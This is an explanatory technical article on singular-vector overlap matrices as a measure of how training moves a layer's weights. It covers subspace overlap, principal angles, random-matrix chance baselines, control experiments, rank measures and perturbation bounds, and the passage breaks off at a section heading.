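# Singular-vector overlap matrices as a measure of how far training moves a layer from its initial weights

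## What does an overlap matrix between singular vectors record?

A singular-vector overlap matrix is a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that compares the singular vectors of two matrices of the same shape. In work on neural networks, the two matrices are usually a layer's weights before and after training. An entry is 0 when a direction of the old matrix is perpendicular to a direction of the new one, and near 1 when the two lie almost along the same line. Researchers use these tables to see which directions of a layer survived training, which mixed and which are new. The method has no founding paper or settled name, and most studies report only a summary of the table. Different summaries can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of matrices, so the exact definitions matter.

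Each layer of a neural network takes a vector of activations $a$ from the layer below, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to every entry, which gives $f(Wa+b)$. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, study a typical small case, an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units, whose second hidden layer has a 512 × 512 weight matrix. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. We call the initial weights $W_0$, the trained weights $W$ and the update $\Delta W = W - W_0$. The initial weights are random when a network is trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, they are that model's weights.

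Every matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W = USV^\top = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the $n$-dimensional input space, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the $m$-dimensional output space. The singular values $s_i$ are non-negative and listed in descending order. Since $Wv_i = s_i u_i$, $W$ maps an activation pattern along $v_i$ to one along $u_i$, scaled by $s_i$. The largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which $W$ can scale the length of any vector.

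The two sides need separate tables because the input side comes from activations and the output side from gradients. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, write the gradient descent update from one example as $\Delta W = -\eta\, g h^\top$, where $h$ is the activation vector that enters the layer, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This matrix has rank one. Up to sign, its only right and left singular vectors are $h$ and $g$, each scaled to unit length. After thousands of steps on many examples, the singular vectors of the summed updates no longer have such a simple interpretation, but the two sides still come from activations and gradients respectively.

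With primes for the trained matrix, the right and left overlap matrices are

$$O^R_{ij} = (v_i \cdot v'_j)^2, \qquad O^L_{ij} = (u_i \cdot u'_j)^2 .$$

Row $i$ corresponds to a singular vector of the initial weights $W_0$ and column $j$ to one of the trained weights $W$. Each entry is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The left and right singular vectors have separate overlap matrices, which can differ greatly. For example, if training only rotated the layer's output, so that $W = RW_0$ for a rotation $R$, the right singular vectors would stay the same and $R$ would rotate the left ones.

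### Which two matrices to compare

The pair $W_0$ and $W$ is the natural one for asking what survived, but the literature uses several others.

- $\Delta W$ with $W_0$: did training act along directions that the layer already had? *MiLoRA* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning through the weaker singular components of a model, takes the top $r$ left singular vectors of each and compares the two sets.
- Two checkpoints, meaning saved copies of the weights from different moments of one run: when did a direction settle? *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares each checkpoint with the final weights in this way.
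- Two updates from the same $W_0$: did two runs, two tasks or two training methods find the same directions? *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) sets the leading right singular vectors of one fine-tuning update against those of another.

Anything that involves $\Delta W$ depends on subtracting the right $W_0$. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which traces the ancestry of released models through overlaps between their updates, derives an example in which the wrong $W_0$ creates an overlap. Two models A and B have a common parent, and their updates have the same left singular vectors and equal singular values, but perpendicular right singular vectors. With the parent as $W_0$, the right overlap between the two updates is 0. With A as $W_0$, the comparison is between $-\Delta W_A$ (the parent minus A) and $\Delta W_B - \Delta W_A$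 (B minus A). Both differences contain $\Delta W_A$ because both are measured from A, and this raises the overlap to 1/2.

The $W_0$ used for comparison can also be wrong in practice. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared a released instruction-tuned version of the language model OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its supposed base model and found a cosine of 0.00 between the two sets of weights, over all 112 matrices. The two models did not share an initialisation. This mismatch was not visible in the singular values of the difference, whose stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, given here as a fraction of full rank) was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the update from the correct parent.

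### Signs, sums and rectangular layers

An SVD determines each pair $(u_i, v_i)$ only up to a joint change of sign, and software picks the sign more or less arbitrarily. Squaring the overlaps removes this ambiguity, and studies that use plain cosines have to take absolute values for the same reason.

If the vectors $v'_j$ form a complete basis of the input space, Pythagoras gives $\sum_j (v_i \cdot v'_j)^2 = 1$ for every old vector $v_i$, and the same argument works for the columns. Every row and every column of the table then sums to 1. An old direction therefore cannot disappear from the table; its overlap can only spread over more columns. It also follows that the average entry is exactly $1/n$ whatever training did, so only the arrangement of the entries carries information. (For unrelated random directions $1/n$ is also the expected size of each single entry.)

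When a layer is rectangular, the thin SVD changes the sums in one of the two tables. Most people compute the thin SVD because it requires less computation. For a layer with 2,048 outputs and 512 inputs, it returns 512 right vectors and 512 left vectors. The right vectors span the whole input space, so the sums in the right table are unchanged. The left vectors span only 512 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional output space, so each row of the left table sums to the share of the old output direction that lies within the range of the new matrix. For two unrelated random matrices, that share is about a quarter. The full SVD restores the sums by adding 1,536 left vectors, but these all have singular value 0, and any orthonormal basis of the leftover space would serve equally well, so their individual entries in the table are arbitrary.

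### Maximum cosine, subspace overlap, principal angles

The simplest summary of the matrix is the best match for each new vector. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compare the leading left singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with all those of the pretrained one, and call a new vector an intruder dimension if its largest cosine falls below a threshold. That cosine is the square root of the largest entry in the vector's column of the overlap matrix, so a cosine threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an overlap of 0.36. (Their formula omits the absolute value, which is needed because a flipped sign would turn a perfect match into a cosine of −1.) The old vectors span the whole space, so an intruder dimension is still a combination of them and its column still sums to 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that overlaps equally with every old vector has an absolute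 cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Subspace overlap compares groups. It adds the entries between the top $k$ old vectors and the top $k$ new ones and divides by $k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j\le k} (v_i\cdot v'_j)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V_k^\top V'_k\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $V_k$ holds the first $k$ vectors as columns and the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and around $k/n$ for random ones. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, uses a variant for groups of different sizes. Low-rank adaptation freezes $W_0$ and trains only an update of the form $\Delta W = BA$, with $B$ and $A$ so narrow that the product has a small rank $r$. To ask whether a rank-8 update found directions that a rank-64 update also found, the paper takes the top $i$ vectors of one and the top $j$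 of the other and divides the sum by the smaller of $i$ and $j$. A value of 1 then means that the larger subspace contains the smaller, which is weaker than saying they coincide.

*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible $R$, so the same update has infinitely many factorisations and the factors cannot be compared entry by entry. Only the subspaces they span are fixed, so that paper compares all $r$ directions at once. *LoRA* took its singular vectors from $A$ alone. This is harmless when comparing all $r$ directions, but less so when comparing fewer, because a suitable $R$ can make any direction in the row space of $A$ the top singular vector of $R^{-1}A$ without changing $\Delta W$. The overlap between the top-1 directions of two $A$ matrices therefore depends partly on which factorisation training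 reached.

The principal angles between two $k$-dimensional subspaces give more detail than a single overlap number. If the columns of $Q$ and $Q'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of the $k \times k$ matrix $Q^\top Q'$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_k$. The first is the smallest angle between any vector of one subspace and any vector of the other, the second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles, because $\lVert Q^\top Q'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$, an identity that *Mostly Reading* (2026) uses to compare LoRA updates trained on different documents. Different sets of angles can have the same average. For $k=2$, an overlap of 0.5 can mean one shared direction and one perpendicular one (angles of 0° and 90°),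 or two directions that have each tilted by 45°.

If $k$ equals the dimension of the space, both subspaces are the whole space and every principal angle is 0, no matter how far the individual vectors turned. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that keeps all $\min(m,n)$ singular vectors on each side, yet for one matrix in the first layer of a language model it reports angles that start at 25–30° and rise towards 90°. Two complete bases cannot produce such angles. The paper also describes principal angles as the tilt between corresponding singular vectors, which is a different quantity because the closest directions in two subspaces need not be singular vectors of either matrix.

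*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* combines the left and right singular vectors in one measure, singular vector agreement, defined as the absolute inner product of the rank-one matrices $u_jv_j^\top$ and $u'_kv_k'^\top$. This factors into $|u_j\cdot u'_k|\,|v_j\cdot v'_k|$, the geometric mean of the left and right overlaps, so it is high only when both the input and output directions match. The paper plots only the diagonal, $j=k$, for up to the first 100 vectors.

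### Three small matrices

Start with $W_0 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, whose singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Suppose that training turns both its input and its output directions by 30° and leaves the singular values alone. Both overlap matrices are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

because $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$ and $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$. The update that does this has a spectral norm of 0.5, a quarter of that of $W_0$.

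Now let $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ become $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$. Neither axis has moved. But the SVD sorts by size, the second axis now comes first, and both overlap matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Anyone who reads only the diagonal would conclude that training replaced everything. The summaries split over this case:

| | 30° rotation | change of order |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine, either new vector | 0.87 | 1 |
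| Subspace overlap, $k=1$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Subspace overlap, $k=2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Singular vector agreement on the diagonal | 0.75 | 0 |

Comparing $\Delta W$ with $W_0$ is the plainest way to explain the reordering. The top singular vector of $\Delta W = \mathrm{diag}(0,2)$ exactly matches the second singular vector of $W_0$, so training amplified a direction that the layer already had.

The third matrix is the identity. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, the product $QIQ^\top$ is again the identity, so every orthonormal basis is a valid set of singular vectors. Software returns one of them, and an overlap with that choice is meaningless. The same is true of singular vectors that share a repeated singular value. Yang and colleagues mention semi-orthogonal matrices, all of whose singular values equal 1, as a popular way to initialise a layer, and for such a layer the comparison of $W_0$ with $W$ is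 meaningless. In the rotation example, both singular values of $\Delta W$ are 0.5, so neither direction of that update can be ranked first.

Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. For example, adding a tiny stretch $\varepsilon$ to the identity along the first axis gives one matrix, and adding the same stretch along the 45° diagonal instead gives another. The two matrices differ by less than $\varepsilon$, but every entry of their overlap matrix is 0.5. The subspace that belongs to a whole group of equal singular values remains well defined, which is a good reason to compare groups when singular values are close together.

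### Bulk and outliers

In a random matrix they do crowd together, in a known pattern. Let $p$ be the larger and $q$ the smaller dimension of a matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. When the matrix is large, its singular values fill a band with the density

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma^2 q\, s}\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}, \qquad s_\pm = \sigma(\sqrt p \pm \sqrt q),$$

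and none lie outside it. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, here in its form for singular values, and the band is the bulk. For the 512 × 512 layer of Thamm and colleagues, the standard Glorot initialisation has variance 1/512, which puts the edges at 0 and 2. The 512 singular values thus sit about 0.004 apart on average, and neighbours can easily mix or trade places.

A spectral outlier is a singular value outside the bulk. After Thamm and colleagues trained their network on the image collection CIFAR-10, most of the layer's singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve, though they had to fit its edges and variance to the data. A few larger values had also appeared that were absent from the random matrix. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derive this pattern for very wide networks. They treat training as adding spikes, which are rank-one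 terms, to the initial matrix. The bulk stays where it was, and a singular value leaves it only when the accumulated spikes pass a threshold that random matrix theory calls the BBP transition. This account holds for simple tasks with few outputs. For language modelling and for ImageNet classification, which has many classes, they find that training reshapes the whole bulk, so a few outliers no longer describe the change.

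An update needs its own noise baseline, and Altaf uses the difference between two random initialisations. On the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction of a fine-tuning update accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for the baseline.

An overlap outlier, unlike a spectral outlier, is an entry of the overlap matrix that is too large to be due to chance. Neither kind of outlier implies the other. If we compare an untrained random matrix with itself, every diagonal entry of the overlap matrix is 1 and therefore an overlap outlier, although the spectrum has no outliers. If we then add a strong spike in random directions, the top singular value leaves the bulk, but its new singular vector has only chance-sized overlaps with the old ones. The result is a spectral outlier whose column contains no overlap outlier, the same pattern that an intruder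 dimension shows.

### Lazy training, rich training and feature learning

How far the weights move depends heavily on the training regime. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy if the network's path stays close throughout training to that of its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around $W_0$. Multiplying a network's output by a large factor $\alpha$ makes training lazy, provided that the output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$, and the gap between the two weight paths is of order $1/\alpha^2$. A lazy network can still fit its data because the factor $\alpha$ magnifies the effect of small weight changes on the output. Chizat and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested performed worse as training became lazier,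 and they doubt that laziness explains the success of deep learning.

Training is rich when the linearisation stops holding. Yang and Hu (2020) report in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that Chizat and a co-author contrasted "lazy" with "active", and that "rich" came from work on a toy model with a small initial scale. Thamm and colleagues use the words a little differently, calling a network lazy if its weights barely change and rich if they end up far from their initial values. The two usages mostly classify networks the same way, but the distance between initial and final weights does not by itself show whether the linearisation held.

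Yang and colleagues define feature learning in terms of activations. They require that the activation vector of a hidden layer of width $n$, and the change in that vector after a gradient step, both have a length of order $\sqrt n$. A typical entry then changes by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Other researchers require more, such as hidden units that compute something interpretable, but Yang and colleagues regard change in their sense as necessary for any stricter definition. Yang and Hu study a broad family of rules that set the initial scale and learning rate according to width. They prove that, under these rules, an infinitely wide network whose training neither blows up nor stalls either learns features or follows the linearised dynamics, but not both. The theorem applies only to the infinite-width limit, and networks of finite width can learn features even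 under rules that give linearised dynamics in that limit.

An overlap matrix is computed from singular vectors alone, without singular values or activations. An update $\Delta W$ directly changes a layer's output (before the nonlinearity) by $\Delta W\,h = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i$, where $h$ is the incoming activation and $s_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular values and the left and right singular vectors of $\Delta W$. The size of this change depends on how strongly the update stretches each input direction $v_i$ and on how much of $h$ lies along it. If one update is a thousand times another, both have the same overlaps with $W_0$, but the larger one changes the output a thousand times as much for the same $h$.

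## How large an overlap can arise by chance?

In a layer 1,024 units wide, an overlap of 0.02 between two singular vectors chosen in advance would be strong evidence of a connection. But if 0.02 were the largest entry in the whole overlap matrix, it would be slightly below the largest entry that two unrelated random matrices usually produce. Both statements follow from the distribution of a single entry.

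That distribution follows from rotational symmetry. If the entries of a matrix are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and equal variance, the probability density of the matrix depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Rotating the input or output space leaves this sum unchanged, so each singular vector is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) uses this argument for symmetric Gaussian matrices, where an eigenvector's expected squared overlap with a fixed direction is $1/N$ in $N$ dimensions. Only one of the two bases has to be random, because a random basis has the same distribution of overlaps with any basis independent of it, including the singular vectors of a trained layer.

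To simulate a random unit vector, draw $n$ standard normal numbers and divide them by their joint length, which is close to $\sqrt n$. An overlap is the square of one component of such a vector, so

$$n\,O_{ij} \approx z^2, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

By chance alone, each entry multiplied by $n$ approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. The mean entry is $1/n$ and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt2/n$. The distribution is very skewed, with about two thirds of the entries below the mean but 5% above $3.84/n$. For $n=1{,}024$, more than 50,000 of the roughly one million entries will exceed this threshold of 0.0038.

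### The largest of many entries

For large $t$, the probability that $z^2$ exceeds $t$ is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi t)}\,e^{-t/2}$. Someone who inspects $N$ entries should expect about one of them to exceed the level at which this probability equals $1/N$. Solving for that level gives

$$O_{\max} \approx \frac{t_N}{n}, \qquad t_N = 2\ln N - \ln\ln N - \ln\pi .$$

With $n=1{,}024$, the largest of the 1,024 entries in one column is about 0.011, a cosine of 0.10. The largest of the million entries in the whole matrix is about 0.023, a cosine of 0.15. The maximum depends on the number of entries searched, $N$, only through its logarithm, so searching 168 such matrices instead of one raises it only to 0.033.

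The maximum varies around this level. The probability that it stays below $(t_N+2x)/n$ is about $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel law for extremes. A cut-off that the maximum exceeds by chance only one time in twenty is therefore higher, about 0.016 for one column and 0.029 for the whole matrix. The entries of one overlap matrix are not quite independent, because every row and column sums to 1, but the cut-off is still safe. The expected number of entries above a level is $N$ times the single-entry probability even when the entries are dependent, and the probability of finding at least one cannot be larger than that expected number.

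Width matters much more than the number of entries searched. The table below gives the typical chance maximum as a cosine.

| Width $n$ | Mean overlap | Best cosine in one column | Best cosine in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 512 | 0.0020 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.057 | 0.085 |

If a study counts every cosine above 0.2 as a match, about 11% of unrelated pairs pass at width 64, or seven in each column. At width 4,096, the probability for a single pair is below $10^{-36}$. The same threshold is therefore useless at width 64 and extremely strict at width 4,096. Random vectors easily satisfy a criterion that looks for low cosines, like the one for intruder dimensions. In a rectangular layer, the two tables also need different thresholds, because $n$ differs between the input and output sides.

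### The baseline for subspaces

Because the mean entry is $1/n$, two random sets of $k$ directions have an average subspace overlap of $k/n$. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt2/n$, regardless of $k$. For the top 16 directions in 1,024 dimensions, chance gives 0.0156 ± 0.0014. A subspace overlap of 0.03 would be well outside that range, although a single entry of 0.03 could arise by chance as the largest of many entries searched. Pooling entries therefore helps when the relation is spread over many pairs of vectors, none of which stands out alone.

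An average over a whole model hides large differences in chance overlap between its matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two random 16-dimensional left subspaces overlap by 0.125 in the key and value matrices, which have 128 outputs, but by only 0.003 in the matrices with 4,864 outputs. Altaf gives a chance value of 0.04 for the average over all matrices, and most of it comes from the key and value matrices.

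*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the $k/n$ baseline for networks with one hidden layer, trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. It compares the top $k$ right singular vectors of the first layer between runs with different random seeds. These vectors lie in the space of input pixels, which all runs share. In one region of small step sizes and large initial weights, where training failed to extract a signal, the overlap stayed near $k/n$ for every $k$.

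### When random vectors are the wrong comparison

An overlap far above the chance level rules out independent, uniformly random directions. It does not show that the model learned anything during training, because two matrices can share a direction for reasons unrelated to learning.

A non-zero mean is the simplest cause of high overlap without training. Take two independent 1,024 × 1,024 Gaussian matrices and add the same constant, a tenth of the entries' standard deviation, to every entry of both. This adds a rank-one matrix whose left and right singular vectors are both the constant vector. It is strong enough to produce a spectral outlier, and random matrix theory gives the top right singular vector of each matrix an overlap of 0.90 with the constant vector. The top right singular vectors of the two matrices therefore overlap by about 0.81, compared with 0.001 by chance.

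Activations can have the same effect even when the weights have zero mean. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activations entering the next layer are never negative. If the inputs to the ReLU are standard normal numbers, two independent activation vectors have a cosine of $1/\pi$, or 0.32, at any large width. The right singular vector of a one-example gradient update is the incoming activation vector, so two such updates from unrelated networks would have a right overlap of about 0.10. Preprocessing can have this effect on a first layer too. If two networks receive images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the average image is not subtracted, both sets of updates will be biased towards that average.

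Park and colleagues saw a related effect when they made the step size too large. Training converged to a worse solution, but the leading direction still agreed between seeds. The leading singular vectors closely matched the principal components of the photographs, which are the directions in which the images vary most. They attribute this to an error signal that fluctuates without a stable direction, so the updates have no consistent relation to the ages. Each update still contains the input image, so on average $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ is proportional to the covariance of the images. The derivation assumes an idealised error signal, but it fits their measurements, and in this case an overlap above $k/n$ mostly reflected the inputs.

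Learned directions also change the overlap expected by chance for the directions that training left alone. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the entries of each singular vector look like normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, as those of a random $m$-dimensional vector should. They tested vector entries, not an overlap matrix between two sets of weights, although the squared entries are overlaps with the coordinate axes. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its standard form assumes independent entries, but the entries of a singular vector are slightly dependent because the vector has unit length. They therefore recalibrated the test on 50,000 simulated unit vectors, so that random vectors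 had an average p-value of 0.5.

In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors with singular values above 2.3, about 14% of the total, failed the test. Some vectors with small singular values had p-values higher than expected for random vectors. Staats and colleagues attribute this to orthogonality. The learned vectors had entries with a non-zero mean, so they pointed partly along the constant vector. All the other vectors had to be perpendicular to them, which pushed the means of their entries unusually close to zero.

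They reproduced the effect without any training. They added a rank-10 matrix to a random 1,024 × 512 matrix, and the average p-value rose from about 0.5 to 0.71. They made the rank-10 matrix by keeping the ten largest singular values of a second random matrix, whose entries had mean −0.01. That mean is small relative to a standard deviation of 0.044, but over half a million entries it adds up to a singular value of 7.2, three times the upper edge of the bulk. Overlap matrices have a similar constraint. If the top 73 of 512 directions match perfectly, the other old and new vectors are confined to the remaining 439 dimensions, so their mean overlap is $1/439$ instead of $1/512$.

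A singular vector that passes a test for randomness can still hold learned information. When Staats and colleagues trained a network on data with some wrong labels, it stored those errors mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random.

### Rank measures and their noise baseline

Rank, which researchers often use to describe how concentrated a fine-tuning update is, also needs a baseline. Altaf argues that a rank measure means little until it is compared with its value for a random matrix of the same shape. His main example is an update from instruction-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 question-and-answer examples. The noise baseline is again the difference between two random initialisations, and all values are fractions of full rank.

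| Measure | Update | Pretrained weights | Noise | Gap between update and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.928 | 12% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared sum | 0.541 | 0.590 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.436 | 78% |

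The entropy effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the sum of squared singular values. Both count directions, giving weak ones less weight. By the measure in the first row, the update is almost indistinguishable from noise, and by the measure in the last, it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both rows are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, which the measures weight differently. The Marchenko–Pastur edge puts the stable rank of even a square Gaussian noise matrix at only a quarter of full rank. The pattern held in all thirteen pairs of released models that Altaf measured, with stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

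Altaf then tested a claim by Wu and colleagues (2025), who inferred that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's weights. He added to each matrix of Qwen3-0.6B a Gaussian update of the same size as the real one. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. With an update that had the real singular values but random directions, accuracy was 5.8%. The real update scored 19.9% with the same prompt, partly because many answers ran past the length limit. Among the answers that finished, 42% were right, compared with 7–8% for the random updates. For this model, the loss of accuracy therefore depended on the singular vectors, which none of the rank measures capture.

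Being far from noise is still an easy test to pass, because the pretrained weights pass it too. Altaf's controls on the training data are more informative. Updates from Wikipedia text and from Python code had stable ranks of 0.093 and 0.094, close to the 0.097 of instruction tuning. Shuffling the words within each Wikipedia document gave 0.042, the most concentrated update of all, and Altaf could not explain why. He also trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the run after swapping the two in a random half of the pairs. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, but their updates had stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055. The experiments cover two small models, and the preference runs only one, but they show that a concentrated update need not reflect anything useful in the data.

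### Shuffles and repeated seeds

A control for an overlap should keep every ordinary source of similarity and remove only the relation being studied. The usual controls differ in which of these sources they keep.

| Control | Holds fixed | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | shape and overall scale | everything else |
| Shuffled weight entries | every value, so also the mean, variance and extremes | the arrangement in rows and columns |
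| $W_0$ from another seed | the trained weights and the distribution of initial weights | the link between $W$ and its own start |
| Second training run | architecture, data source and settings | initial weights, data order or both |
| Scrambled text or swapped labels | most of the data and the amount of training | the pattern that the data could teach |

Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix takes little compute and preserves their mean, so overlap caused by a non-zero mean remains after the shuffle and is counted as chance. Shuffling does not preserve the overlap caused by ReLU activations, whose positive mean gives the updates a common input direction. If the gradient averages to zero over a layer's outputs, the entries of the update do too, and a shuffle destroys that direction. The real overlap will then look significant even though it came only from positive activations. Training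 on the same inputs with random labels is a better control in that case, because the activations keep their positive mean.

For networks trained from scratch, the most direct test of whether a trained matrix retains anything from its initialization is to compute the overlap again with $W_0$ replaced by the initial weights from another seed. Both comparisons use the same trained matrix, so its changes from training are present in both. This control is rarely possible for fine-tuning, because few developers release a second pretrained model that differs only in its seed.

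Repeated runs measure how much a result varies when nothing of interest has changed. In Altaf's runs on instruction, Wikipedia and code data, repeating a run with a different seed and data sample changed the stable rank by at most 0.0014 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.0003 on SmolLM2-360M. On SmolLM2, the differences between kinds of data were at least ten times larger, so they were not seed noise. Because the seed and data sample changed together, the repeated runs give a fair estimate of the total variation but cannot separate the two causes. In fine-tuning, both runs also start from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison still includes any similarity those weights cause in the updates.

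## How does a change in the weights alter the overlap matrix?

The chance levels in the last section apply to two unrelated matrices, but a trained layer's weights $W = W_0 + E$ are its initial weights $W_0$ plus a change $E$. The overlap matrix between $W$ and $W_0$ is the identity when $E = 0$ and departs from it as $E$ grows. If $E$ is random noise, it spreads the diagonal entries into nearby ones. A strong new direction adds a column with no large entries, and an update along an existing direction can leave the matrix unchanged.

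### Small changes

Suppose that $E$ is small and $W_0$ has no repeated singular values. To first order in $E$, the new left singular vector $u'_j$ is the old $u_j$ plus a component along every other old vector $u_i$:

$$u_i\cdot u'_j \;\approx\; \frac{s_j\,(u_i^\top E v_j) + s_i\,(u_j^\top E v_i)}{s_j^2 - s_i^2}.$$

The original layer maps the input direction $v_j$ onto $u_j$ alone. $E$ sends $v_j$ towards $u_i$ by the amount $u_i^\top E v_j$, and sends $v_i$ towards $u_j$ by the amount $u_j^\top E v_i$. Both amounts affect the left vectors because the left and right vectors have to turn in pairs. The formula for the right vectors is the same with $s_i$ and $s_j$ swapped in the numerator. Squaring the component gives the entry of the overlap matrix.

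The denominator equals $(s_j - s_i)(s_j + s_i)$, so when two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their vectors a lot. For example, if $W_0 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $E$ has a small number $\varepsilon$ in both off-diagonal positions, the first vector tilts towards the second by about $\varepsilon$ radians. If $W_0$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1.01, 1)$, the same change tilts it by about $100\,\varepsilon$ radians, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 turns the vector by about 6°.

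Not every change has this effect. If the two off-diagonal entries are $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, the gap cancels from the formula and the tilt is only $\varepsilon/3$ in the first case and about $\varepsilon/2$ in the second. In general, the formula divides the symmetric part of $E$, written in the old singular vectors, by the difference of the singular values, and the antisymmetric part by their sum. Random noise contains both parts in equal amounts, so how much it mixes the vectors depends on the gaps.

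Every column of the table sums to 1, so the diagonal entry falls by the sum of the off-diagonal entries that appear in its column. In *Eigenvector dynamics*, Allez and Bouchaud (2012) write out the expansion to second order for symmetric matrices, which shows this loss explicitly. They warn that the expansion holds only while the entries of the change are small compared with the spacing of the eigenvalues. They also describe how, when a growing change drives two eigenvalues together, the eigenvalues generically come close and then move apart without crossing, and their eigenvectors mix strongly while they are close. If the change keeps growing in the same way, each vector usually ends up along the other's old direction, and the table shows the same swap as when $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ changes to $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$.

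### Bounds on how far a subspace can turn

Two classical theorems limit the rotation without assuming that $E$ is tiny. The Davis–Kahan theorem covers symmetric matrices. Choose a group of $k$ eigenvectors whose old eigenvalues lie in some interval, and suppose that every new eigenvalue outside the corresponding new group is at least $\delta$ away from that interval. The largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces then satisfies

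$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\delta},$$

where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the spectral norm. Wedin's theorem is the version for singular vectors. For the top $k$ left and right subspaces,

$$\max\left(\sin\theta_k^{L},\ \sin\theta_k^{R}\right) \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{s'_k - s_{k+1}},$$

provided that the denominator, the gap between the $k$-th new singular value and the next old one, is positive. In words, a subspace can turn only as far as the size of the change divided by the gap that isolates the subspace. Since subspace overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, it cannot fall below 1 minus the square of this bound.

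The bound is strong for a singular vector whose singular value is well separated from the others. If the top singular value of a layer is 4, the others are at most 2, and the change in the weights has spectral norm 0.2, then the new top singular value is at least 3.8. The sine of the angle between the old and new top singular vectors is therefore at most 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, and their overlap is at least 0.988.

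Inside the bulk, a gap of 0.002 makes the bound useless for any change whose spectral norm is above 0.002, because the bound then exceeds 1, which no sine can do. Heavy crowding of singular values is also a practical problem in language models. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fixed a set of predictions about fine-tuned layers before testing them. The only one that failed was that Wedin's bound would meaningfully limit the rotation.

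### How much noise the bulk can take

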